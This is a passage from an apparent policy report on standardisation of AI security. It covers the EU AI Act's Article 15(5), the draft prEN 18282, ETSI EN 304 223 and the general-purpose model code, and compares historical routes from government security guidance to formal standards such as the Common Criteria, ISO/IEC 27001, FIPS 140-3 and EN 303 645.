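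## The view that the law decides which text prevails

A company that sells AI systems can ignore both NIST's taxonomy and ETSI's standard unless a customer or a law gives it a reason to follow one. On this view, texts converge only where a law attaches consequences to one of them. Companies then follow the text that protects them in front of a regulator, auditors learn to check compliance with it, and organizations that publish other documents align them with it or lose readers. Without such a law, several documents can coexist for as long as somebody maintains them.

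US law gives companies little reason to choose between government guidance and formal standards. The 1995 Act that makes federal agencies prefer consensus standards does not legally protect companies that follow them. The European Union's AI Act does offer that protection, and one of its requirements concerns attacks on AI systems, so the EU is the best place to test the view that the law decides which text prevails.

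### From a legal duty to a presumption

Most of the Act's technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of how it is used, for example in remote biometric identification.

Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses in them to change their use, what they produce or how well they perform. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

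An engineer can't build a system from Article 15(5) alone, because it requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but contains no test for deciding whether they are. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the parallel one on general-purpose models. A provider can make its own case that a system complies, but it risks an authority disagreeing once the product is on sale.

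Article 40 reduces that risk. A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not conform. Using the standard remains voluntary.

The Commission could refuse to give a standard this status even if national bodies had approved it unanimously. It first sends the standards bodies a request that specifies which legal requirements to cover. Its officials observe the committee's meetings but don't draft the text. After publication, the Commission compares the standard with the Act, and it told the European Ombudsman that it cites a standard only if this assessment is positive.

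If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write the rules itself. The European Commission's *Article 41* calls these rules common specifications, and they give the same presumption. The Commission must have requested a standard first, and at least one of the following must be true:

- no standards body accepted the request
- the standards bodies missed the deadline
- the standards do too little about fundamental rights concerns
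- the standards do not comply with the request

The Commission must also have cited no standard that covers the requirements, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

Common specifications are official texts with legal force, but the Act requires the Commission to repeal them, or at least the overlapping parts, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. The British government, by contrast, can choose whether to withdraw its code.

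### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, responded with the draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Its stated objective is to support implementation of Article 15(5).

The Act shaped even the draft's table of contents. Article 15(5) lists five problems and requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. The draft's main chapter on measures takes the five problems in the same order and groups its advice on each under the same five verbs. A section on threats to generative models comes last and takes up about a page. The Act's list does not mention prompt injection, although the draft defines both the direct and indirect forms. The draft also takes 13 of its definitions from EU law. It adapts its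 definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so the committee did use international work where the Act left it free to do so.

The draft deals only with security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional computer security to other standards. JTC 21 wrote it for high-risk systems, though other providers may use it. It is meant to be used with the other harmonised standards under the Act and does not set up a separate process for managing risk. A provider who cannot reasonably use a particular technique may substitute another if they justify the choice in the technical documentation.

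A standard that leaves out ordinary servers can probably support a presumption of conformity for only part of the duty in Article 15(5). The article covers attackers who exploit system vulnerabilities in general, and many of them will break in through an ordinary server.

Annex ZA, at the end of the draft, is about the relationship between the standard and the requirements of the Act that it aims to cover. According to the Commission's FAQ, annexes of this kind map the legal requirements to the clauses of a standard. A provider can use the map to see which clauses it has to follow for each requirement, and an authority can use it to see where the presumption of conformity ends. The annex has no such effect until the Commission cites the standard.

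That is still some way off. The draft was submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*. Public comments closed on 14 July in Lithuania, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), and on 15 July in Germany, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public. The remaining stages in the Lithuanian entry are the closure of the enquiry and a formal vote.

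EN 18286, the first standard to complete the whole process, gives an idea of the time still needed. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the internal procedures a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* dates the start of its enquiry to 30 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July 2026. The standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert.

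At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would publish the cybersecurity standard around February 2027, and the Commission would cite it in April. That would leave providers more than seven months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The estimate assumes that the vote is favourable, that the comments cause no long dispute, and that the Commission accepts the text as quickly as it accepted EN 18286, which covers procedures rather than defences against attackers.

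### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is a full European Standard, already published, and broader than prEN 18282 because it includes ordinary security practice. But a provider who follows all 72 of its provisions gains no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard. EU law defines a harmonised standard as one that a European body has adopted on the basis of a Commission request. ETSI had no request for EN 304 223, since the Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC.

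A provider can still use its compliance with EN 304 223 as part of its argument that its system satisfies Article 15, and ETSI's notes on how the standard's terms relate to the Act may help. But the provider has to make that argument, whereas a provider that follows a cited standard can leave it to the authority to argue that the system does not satisfy the article.

If the law produces convergence, EN 304 223 should be used less in the EU once the Commission cites the finished version of prEN 18282, at least among providers of high-risk systems. It could remain in use among the many companies whose systems are not high-risk and organisations that deploy AI without selling it. ETSI could also revise its standard to match prEN 18282. None of this has happened yet, so the prediction is untested.

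British companies may end up with both EN 304 223 and a standard designed for the AI Act. The UK is outside the EU, but BSI belongs to CEN and would have to publish a British edition of the AI Act standard.

The law can also separate European standards from international ones. The Commission says it prefers international standards and that the European bodies can adopt them in full, but it will request a new text when an international one does not fit the Act. For quality management, the Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, did not match the Act's, so it requested what became EN 18286.

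Something similar is happening in security. EN 18286 became applicable on the day ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090. ISO/IEC 27090 is much closer in subject to Article 15(5) than EN 18286 is, but it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC could adopt it as a European Standard, but it is guidance, so authorities would have little to check. So even if the law settles which text prevails in Europe, a company that sells AI systems worldwide may need EN 18282 for European regulators and ISO/IEC 27090 for customers elsewhere.

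### The code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, providers of these models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

For these providers, the Act relies on a code of practice instead of a standard. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups behind the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published its safety and security chapter in July 2025, and the Commission later endorsed the code. Because outside experts led the drafting, the code is not official guidance in the ordinary sense, but it depends on the Commission's approval, and no standards body voted on it.

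The security commitments are mainly meant to stop unauthorised people from obtaining the model. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that providers must protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the model's life. The chapter also covers insiders, such as an employee who might copy the model. Providers of high-risk systems worry more about someone manipulating the system's output, which is the main subject of Article 15(5).

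Under the law, the code is a temporary measure until a standard replaces it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The British government hoped to bring about the same sequence by agreement.

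Until then the code has a weaker effect than a standard. According to its text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to remove the Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding legal act, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

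The law treats the code as a stopgap, but it could guide the security of general-purpose models for years because a replacement does not seem close. The Commission's FAQ says that the standards in development focus on high-risk systems. The Act allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models too, but a committee would then have to agree on how the largest AI companies should protect their most valuable property. Meanwhile the code has become more important. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

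### A route through the Cyber Resilience Act

Providers of some high-risk systems can satisfy Article 15(5) through the Cyber Resilience Act, without using prEN 18282. The Act is an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, from routers to password managers. If a high-risk AI system falls under the Act and meets its essential cybersecurity requirements, authorities must treat the system as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

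The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the European Commission requested it, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its life. More than 30 standards are in preparation, many of them for particular types of product. The general principles are unlikely to cover how to detect poisoned training data, so a company using this route may still want an AI-specific text.

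The Commission sent its request for standards to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ETSI can therefore write standards that indirectly help a provider comply with the AI Act, even though EN 304 223 is not one of the texts requested. This counts against the view that the law will produce a single text, because two manufacturers of high-risk systems could meet the same duty by following different families of standards.

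The Omnibus tries to reduce this kind of duplication elsewhere by requiring the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and the EU's older product laws. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that companies building high-risk systems would then need only one set of standards for both. Machinery makers can also use standards cited under the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements of the machinery law, until that law has its own AI standards. Once a text has legal effect under one law, legislators find it convenient to reuse it in another.

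### Lawmakers had to wait for the standards

The main objection to this view is that the EU postponed its own law partly because the standards were late. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found that the work was going more slowly than participants expected. Committees struggled even to agree on which new projects to start and what they should cover.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems classified by their use, and a year later for those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying these dates to the readiness of standards and other support. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that this support was available, or on a fixed date if that came first. Slow work by a standards committee could therefore have delayed the duties automatically, but only until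 that fixed date.

The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have started.

The European Union attributes the delay to late standards, but also to the slow creation of national authorities and of the system for assessing products, which might have forced a postponement anyway. Common specifications, which Article 41 allows the Commission to write when the standards committees fail to deliver, were late too. Using that power for cybersecurity would be harder now that prEN 18282 has reached the enquiry stage, because the Commission can hardly argue that no standard is in prospect.

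Defenders of the view can answer that legislators changed only the date from which providers must meet the security duty in Article 15(5), and that the standards bodies are still writing to the Commission's request. Because the dates are fixed, a late standard also hurts the companies whose experts are helping to write it. If EN 18282 is not ready by December 2027, their systems will have to meet the duty without the presumption of conformity that would have made compliance easier to prove.

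How much pressure this creates depends on whether the companies believe the dates will hold. Legislators have already postponed them once rather than impose duties without standards, and some companies may expect another delay. The committee also decides most of what "appropriate" security means in practice, since Article 15(5) doesn't define the word. The Commission can reject the committee's standard, but it would then have to wait for a revision or write the specifications itself. EU law therefore determines which kind of text will prevail, but relies on a committee to write it.

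## Earlier security fields where official documents became formal standards

Since the 1980s, official documents have become formal standards in at least four fields of security: computer product evaluation, information security management, cryptographic modules and consumer devices. These cases are the best historical support for treating AI security guidance as the first draft of a standard. Comparing them shows how long the process took and what governments did with their own documents afterwards, but they are not a representative sample, because in other fields the official text stayed separate.

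### Product evaluation: from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In the late 1960s, US defence agencies began to share computers among many users, including some without clearance to see the secret files stored on those computers. The Department of Defense first paid for research into secure operating systems. In the late 1970s, it decided instead to publish security criteria that makers of commercial products could build to. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, credits much of this change to Steve Walker, an official who had previously managed the research.

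The US Department of Defense set up the National Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency in 1981. In August 1983, the center published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which became known as the Orange Book for its cover's colour. The department reissued the criteria in 1985, with some revisions, as one of its own standards, according to Chokhani (1992).

The Orange Book sorted products into classes. C2, one of the lower classes, required a system to let users control who could open their files and to keep an audit log. B1 also required the system to label files by secrecy and stop programs from copying secret data into files that people with a lower clearance could read. The highest class, A1, required a verified design. Government evaluators examined each product and assigned it a class.

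Vendors soon found that the evaluators read the book differently from the people who had written it. The writers had worked on computer security together for years and shared an understanding of phrases such as "named objects", which the evaluators had to interpret for themselves. An early draft had given examples of real systems for each class, but the Center removed them before publication. IBM's product RACF was one of the examples for C2, but the evaluators put it in C1 in 1984. Lipner thinks IBM should have expected this, since RACF lacked a control that the book plainly required. Other disputes had no such clear answer, and evaluators and vendors argued about them in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

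Evaluators also asked for more design documents at the lower classes than vendors had expected. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers. Much of what a vendor had to do therefore came from the Center's interpretations, so the Orange Book alone was a poor guide to passing an evaluation.

By 1990 it was clear that the government had also been wrong to expect commercial customers to want the secrecy labels of class B1 and above. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluators completed at most four evaluations a year up to 1991, but they completed 17 in 1994. The 1987 purchasing rule seems to have done more to spread the criteria than their technical merits did.

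Only American vendors could submit products to the Center, so other countries set up their own schemes. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), a joint text by France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The four countries circulated a draft in 1990 and issued a revised version in 1991. A company that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic then had to pay for two evaluations of the same product.

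Talks on a single scheme began in the early 1990s and led to the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and ITSEC. The governments that developed it let ISO and IEC publish the text as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999, 16 years after the Orange Book. They kept the right to revise and distribute it, and they still offer their own edition for free.

The text changed a great deal as it became a formal standard. Each Orange Book class combined a fixed set of security features with a fixed degree of scrutiny. According to *Musings on a Book of Orange*, people found these packages restrictive, and the Common Criteria separated the features from the scrutiny so that users could choose each to suit the threats they faced. The result is a catalogue of possible requirements and a common way of writing them down. Someone else has to decide what a firewall or an operating system must do, usually by writing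 a "protection profile" for that type of product. Governments have written many of these profiles themselves, so officials have kept much of the choice of requirements.

Agreement between governments did not make evaluations more useful. Vendors complained about the cost and said certificates arrived when a newer version of the product was already on sale. Evaluators still demanded extensive design documents. From the late 1990s, independent researchers found many flaws in commercial software, which by Lipner's account made it evident that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. By 2005, people running some of the national schemes doubted whether the process worked, and the members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit.

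In 2014 the countries narrowed their agreement to recognise one another's certificates. It had covered the first four of the seven levels of scrutiny, but now covers only the first two, plus evaluations against protection profiles that an international group of experts and governments has written for a type of product. A vendor that wants a deeper evaluation recognised abroad must now rely on regional agreements or approach countries separately. The countries kept a common text but trusted it less, and put more effort into profiles for particular types of product.

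### Security management: from a trade department's code to ISO/IEC 27001

In 1992 the UK's Department of Trade and Industry formed a working party with leading businesses to write a code of practice on information security, according to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*. *Information Security Standards* mentions Shell and several major banks, which had a reputation for good security. The code appeared in 1993. It became a British Standard, BS 7799, on 15 February 1995, according to the catalogue entry for BSI's *Information security management* (1995).

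By the time BSI revised the standard in 1999, it had two parts. Part 1 gave advice, and Part 2 set requirements against which an auditor could certify an organisation. BSI submitted only Part 1 to ISO and IEC. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) says that BSI led the drive for international acceptance, mainly by persuading the two bodies to put the code on their fast track, which went straight to a vote.

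The vote took place in 2000 and caused lasting resentment. CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* reports that many small countries supported the text but Britain was the only G7 member to do so. Each country has one vote in ISO, and a draft needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies voting, so the large economies could be outvoted. Canada, Germany and the United States had reason to object because they already had competing documents.

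Critics said that ISO had passed the text too hastily and that the text covered what managers should do but not how to do it. SC Media's *ISO 17799* adds the complaint that the fast track left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards. The dates support this complaint. On 29 September 2000, ITWeb's *BS7799 accepted as international information security standard* (2000) announced that the text had won enough votes and that delegates would meet in Tokyo in November to consider the comments. ISO's catalogue entry for *Information technology — Code of practice for information security management* (2000) dates its publication to 29 November. The delegates and editors therefore had at most four weeks to settle the comments and finish the text of ISO/IEC 17799.

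Some opponents disliked the way the document made security look like a list of tasks instead of a continuing process, so the checklist material was moved to an appendix. Others did not want a standard at all. Alicia Clay, a NIST manager on the committee that edited ISO/IEC 17799, told CIO that many national bodies would gladly have accepted the text as a technical report, which carries less weight. She also pointed out that Britain would not have wanted this because "people don't generally talk about conformance to reports."

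Companies could obtain certificates against BS 7799 but not against ISO/IEC 17799, so for several years the British standard had more practical use even though the international one had higher status.

In *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002), NIST judged that the standard had too little detail to support a certification programme or a thorough security review. It reported that the United States strongly favoured the major revision then under way, led by one editor from Germany and one from Britain. It referred readers to other documents for detailed instructions, including many of its own free guides. It also said that the ISO/IEC committee had no plans for an international equivalent of Part 2 of the British standard BS 7799.

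ISO and IEC reversed their position within three years. According to 27kay's *ISO 27001 history*, they adopted Part 2 of BS 7799 as ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005 and published the revised code of practice the same year. In 2007 they renumbered the code as ISO/IEC 27002, and ISO notes in the foreword that the technical content did not change. ISO/IEC 27001 became the best-known standard for managing information security and the one companies cite when they call themselves certified.

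The early criticism suggests that the British text needed more international work in 2000. Critics still improved it after the vote, and the countries that had opposed it took part in the revision. The fast track postponed much of the argument until after publication. The drawback was that, for five years, the published standard was one its own editors were rewriting. Phil Mellinger, then head of information security at the payments company First Data, blamed the vagueness of ISO/IEC 17799 on writing documents "through consensus". His explanation fits poorly with the standard's history, since the international committee had changed little of the British original.

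The British government gave up control of its text more completely here than in any of the other fields. It appears to have kept no rival version of the code after BSI took it over. In October 2000 it also withdrew its support for c:cure, a British certification scheme for BS 7799 dating from 1997, because auditors had by then accepted European rules for certifying organisations. It had less to lose than a security agency would have, because the code gave general management advice, much of it from companies, and no government system depended on its exact wording.

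### Cryptographic modules: NIST points to an ISO text

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data and protects the keys. US federal agencies must use modules that have passed tests against a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS), which NIST develops and the Secretary of Commerce approves. NIST published the first FIPS for these modules, FIPS 140-1, in 1994, after a working group of government and industry experts drew up the requirements. It set four levels of security in each of 11 areas, so a module for routine office data could have less protection than one guarding large transfers of money. FIPS 140-2 replaced it in 2001.

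In 2006, ISO and IEC based the first edition of their standard, ISO/IEC 19790, on FIPS 140-2, according to NIST (2019). American and Canadian experts supported the work and helped attract reviewers from other countries to the next edition, which came out in 2012.

Meanwhile NIST was struggling to update its own document. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Development* (2017) records that the agency announced a successor to FIPS 140-2 in January 2005, issued drafts in July 2007 and December 2009, and asked for more comments on parts of the second draft in August 2012. According to the Federal Register (2019), the US government's official journal, there was no consensus to move forward until ISO and IEC revised their standard. In August 2015 NIST asked whether it should use the ISO/IEC text instead. Of the 17 organisations and individuals that replied, 11 supported a revised standard, five were neutral and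 one was opposed. The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, more than 14 years after the first announcement.

In that time ISO and IEC had published two editions, so here the agency was slower than the international committee.

FIPS 140-3 contains few requirements of its own, and NIST calls it essentially a "pointer" to the international standard. NIST cited the 1995 law on consensus standards as one reason for the change. Another was that companies now build and sell commercial cryptography worldwide, so a separate American standard made less sense.

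NIST nevertheless kept control of the parts that matter most to a government. ISO/IEC 19790 allows a national authority to replace several of its annexes, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* lists the documents that do so. NIST replaces the whole of the annexes on:

- approved encryption algorithms and other security functions
- methods of generating and exchanging keys
- ways for a user to prove their identity to the module
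- tests for attacks that leave the module intact, such as measuring its power consumption

It also adjusts the rules on the documents a manufacturer must supply. A module can satisfy the body of the ISO/IEC standard and still fail in the United States if it uses an algorithm that is not on NIST's list. NIST was therefore too optimistic when it said in its 2019 announcement that a product that follows the standard would use encryption acceptable both inside and outside the United States.

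NIST also publishes detailed interpretations, and its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records updates in February, April, August and November 2026. In August 2024, NIST published three new algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers and added test requirements for them the same day. An ISO ballot could not have moved that quickly. Supporters of a separate track for AI security want the same division of labour, but here the standard and the interpretations work as one scheme.

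### The cost of pointing to a dated edition

A government that refers to another body's standard must either name a particular edition or accept whichever is latest. During the 2015 consultation, one commenter worried that the United States would have to follow future versions it had not chosen. NIST avoided this by citing the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and a 2017 edition of the companion standard on testing. It also reserved the right to write a replacement if ISO and IEC made a change it considered inadequate for federal security.

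The drawback appeared on 26 February 2025, when ISO and IEC published a new edition of ISO/IEC 19790. ISO (2025) lists the 2012 edition as withdrawn. That May, a companion specification, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Testing cryptographic modules in their field* (ISO, 2025), referred to the new edition. In October the United States adopted the new edition unchanged as a national standard, *INCITS/ISO/IEC 19790:2025* (Information Technology Industry Council, 2025). But NIST's FIPS 140-3 page, updated on 13 November 2025, still directed manufacturers to the 2012 edition, so the current American national standard and the American government's own standard were based on different editions of the same text.

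Much of the new edition came from experience with FIPS 140-3. The testing company atsec, in *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* (2025), credits five years of feedback from government staff, laboratories and manufacturers. These groups helped fix the problems they had met in the old edition, but then had to keep using it, because NIST can't adopt the new edition just by changing the date in its reference. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025) reports that the new edition introduces concepts such as secure containers and device attestation, in which a device proves what it is running. Carolyn French, the standard's lead editor, told the conference that some areas would need official interpretation before NIST could adopt it.

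Manufacturers had also barely finished moving from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* puts the end of that transition at 21 September 2026, when the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates lost their active status and no longer qualified a module for new federal purchases. ISO and IEC had replaced the edition of their standard on which FIPS 140-3 is based almost 19 months before that date.

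Readers also lost free access. Anyone could download FIPS 140-2, but NIST warns that everyone who works with the ISO/IEC standards must have their own copy. Seven commenters in 2015 worried about how this would affect researchers, academics and small organisations. NIST has responded by giving away a limited number of copies.

### Consumer devices: a British code becomes a European Standard

Makers of cheap cameras, toys and other connected products often left out basic protections, and many shipped every unit with the same password. On 14 October 2018 the British government published 13 guidelines in its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security*. IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday objects that connect to a network. The first three guidelines were to avoid default passwords, give people a way to report vulnerabilities and keep software updated.

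ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019. According to SCL's *ETSI issues new Internet of Things cybersecurity standard*, the specification builds on the code, but ETSI designed it for European and wider needs. The European Standard, EN 303 645, followed in June 2020, only 20 months after the code. The UK's AI security code later took the same route through ETSI.

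ETSI kept the 13 headings but continued to revise the text. In a draft from November 2019, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2019), the eleventh heading is about making it easy for consumers to delete personal data. In the final text, ETSI's *SIST EN 303 645 V2.1.1:2020* (2020), it refers to users and "user data" instead. ETSI also added a separate chapter on data protection after the 13 headings. Rogerson (2024), in *ETSI issues guidelines for consumer IoT security*, reports a further revision in September 2024.

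The standard is used well beyond Britain. ETSI's *Consumer IoT security* describes national schemes based on it, a translation by a Japanese government agency, and agreements for mutual recognition between Singapore's scheme and those of Finland and Germany. A British code could have inspired similar schemes, but foreign governments would have found it harder to base certificates on a text that British ministers could rewrite at will.

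Britain then made part of the content compulsory. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers of connected consumer products have had to meet baseline requirements that, according to the UK government's *Secure by design*, are based on both the code and EN 303 645. The rules cover only three of the 13 guidelines:

- Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user.
- The manufacturer must publish a way to report security problems.
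- The manufacturer must state how long it will provide security updates.

The legal requirement on software updates is weaker than the guideline behind it. The code told companies to keep software updated, but the law lets them choose how long to provide updates as long as they announce the period. A manufacturer can show compliance by meeting the matching provisions of EN 303 645, so the standard has legal weight in Britain. The government also kept the code, and its other ten guidelines remain voluntary.

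### The EU has a different standard written

The European Union requested new standards for its own rules on connected devices, even though EN 303 645 was already a successful European Standard. The rules extended an existing law on radio equipment, which covers anything that communicates by radio, including Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Since 1 August 2025, that law has also required protection of networks, protection of personal data and safeguards against fraud. At the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC wrote a new series, EN 18031, with one part for each of these requirements.

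The most likely explanation is legal, and it also keeps ETSI's AI standard from giving a presumption of conformity. ETSI had not written EN 303 645 at the Commission's request, and the standard's provisions did not follow the three requirements of the radio law. EN 303 645 is also limited to consumer devices, while the radio law covers professional equipment too. In principle the Commission could have asked ETSI to adapt its standard, and a shared text would have saved manufacturers some work.

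Even the purpose-built standard did not fully satisfy the European Commission. Its *Summary list of harmonised standards* (2025) limits its citation of EN 18031-1. For example, the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption of conformity. A guide from the Spanish government explains a restriction on EN 18031-3, the part on fraud. That standard accepts four kinds of method for securing software updates, but the Commission considered none of them sufficient alone for equipment that handles money. A manufacturer of such equipment can follow the standard fully and still have to prove separately that its updates are secure.

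EN 18031 was meant to limit duplication. In Compliance Magazine's *RED's Cybersecurity Requirements Update* points out that each part maps its requirements to the matching provisions of EN 303 645, so a manufacturer that has already met the older standard can reuse some of its evidence. It may still have to pay for more testing. BSI tests connected products against EN 303 645 and now sells tests against EN 18031 as well, a situation similar to the two evaluations that computer vendors faced in the 1990s.

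The device case therefore supports two of the views about AI security. A government's code quickly became a standard and foreign governments used it, as supporters of the first-draft view would expect. But when the EU needed a text with legal force, it commissioned another one despite the popularity of EN 303 645. EN 304 223 is in a similar position relative to the draft AI Act standard, prEN 18282, and has had far less time to win users.

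The table compares the four cases. The times run from the first official text to the first international or European standard.

| Field and official text | Formal standard and route | Time | Main changes on the way | The official text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product evaluation: Orange Book (1983), ITSEC (1991) | ISO/IEC 15408 (1999); governments merged their criteria and let ISO and IEC publish the result | 16 years | Fixed classes became a catalogue of requirements | The Common Criteria replaced both; governments still publish their own edition of it |
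| Security management: UK trade department's code (1993) | BS 7799 (1995), then ISO/IEC 17799 (2000) by fast track and ISO/IEC 27001 (2005) | 7 years | Few before the 2000 vote; a major revision by 2005 | The government appears to have kept no rival version |
| Cryptographic modules: FIPS 140-1 (1994), FIPS 140-2 (2001) | ISO/IEC 19790 (2006), based on FIPS 140-2 | 12 years | National authorities may replace several annexes | FIPS 140-3 (2019) points to the 2012 ISO/IEC edition, with NIST's changes |
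| Consumer devices: UK code (2018) | ETSI TS 103 645 (2019), then EN 303 645 (2020) | 20 months | The 13 headings stayed; ETSI added a chapter on data protection | The government kept the code and made three of its 13 guidelines compulsory in 2024 |

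## Earlier security fields where official guidance stayed separate

In 2005 NIST published the first edition of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The same year, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security that began as a British code. More than 20 years later, organisations still use both. Official guidance has also stayed separate from formal standards in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme and cloud computing, although in each of these fields somebody tried to connect the two, usually with a crosswalk.

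### SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001

Since 2006, US federal agencies have had to choose security controls from NIST SP 800-53 for all systems except national security systems. Contractors that run systems for an agency have to follow it too. Anyone else may use it for free. No general law requires ISO/IEC 27001, but many customers want to see a certificate. *Analysis and Comparison of the NIST SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001:2013* (Kurii and Opirskyy) describes certification as a prerequisite for certain contracts.

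ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST SP 800-53 serve different purposes. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to set up a process for managing risk, but lets it decide which parts of its business to include and which controls it needs. An annex lists possible controls, 114 in the 2013 edition and 93 in the 2022 edition. SP 800-53 has about 1,000, counting "enhancements", which are additions that make a control stricter. NIST sorts federal systems into three levels by how much harm a breach would do, and gives each level a baseline, a set of controls to start from. The US government can therefore tell the owners of thousands of systems which controls to start from.

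To adopt NIST's controls, ISO and IEC would have needed national delegations to agree on hundreds of controls written for one government. If agencies had switched to ISO/IEC 27001, they would have lost their baselines, and NIST would have lost the power to change the controls whenever it wanted. In August 2025, for example, NIST added a control and two enhancements to *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the current edition of SP 800-53, in what it called a minor release.

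### How a crosswalk works

NIST publishes a crosswalk for organisations that use both its own controls and those of ISO/IEC. The crosswalk matches each NIST control with any ISO/IEC controls that would achieve the same purpose.

One example is SI-2, on fixing flaws in software. In the fourth revision of SP 800-53, NIST requires an organisation to:

- find, report and correct flaws
- test updates before installing them
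- install security updates within a period that the organisation sets
- include this work in its procedures for managing system configurations

No single control in ISO/IEC 27001 covers all of this, so NIST matches SI-2 to four controls in the 2013 edition. These cover managing technical vulnerabilities, controlling changes to systems, reviewing applications after a change of platform, and reporting weaknesses. The ISO/IEC control on technical vulnerabilities in turn matches four NIST controls, including SI-2. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can look up SI-2 in the table and reuse the evidence it gave its auditor on the four matching controls.

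NIST's table matching its controls to ISO/IEC controls leaves out some detail. NIST treats SI-2 as fully matched by the ISO/IEC control on vulnerabilities, although that control calls for appropriate measures and doesn't make the organisation set a deadline for installing updates. The table also covers only the basic version of each NIST control, so a company that relies on it could miss the enhancements, including one that NIST added to SI-2 in August 2025.

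NIST uses an asterisk to mark ISO/IEC controls that only partly match its own. *International information security standards*, an appendix to the fourth revision of SP 800-53, gives the example of PM-10, a control on authorising systems. The matching ISO/IEC control requires an organisation to define and allocate security responsibilities. This covers only the first of PM-10's three parts, which is about giving people specific roles. Without the asterisk, a reader could assume that meeting the ISO/IEC control was enough to meet PM-10.

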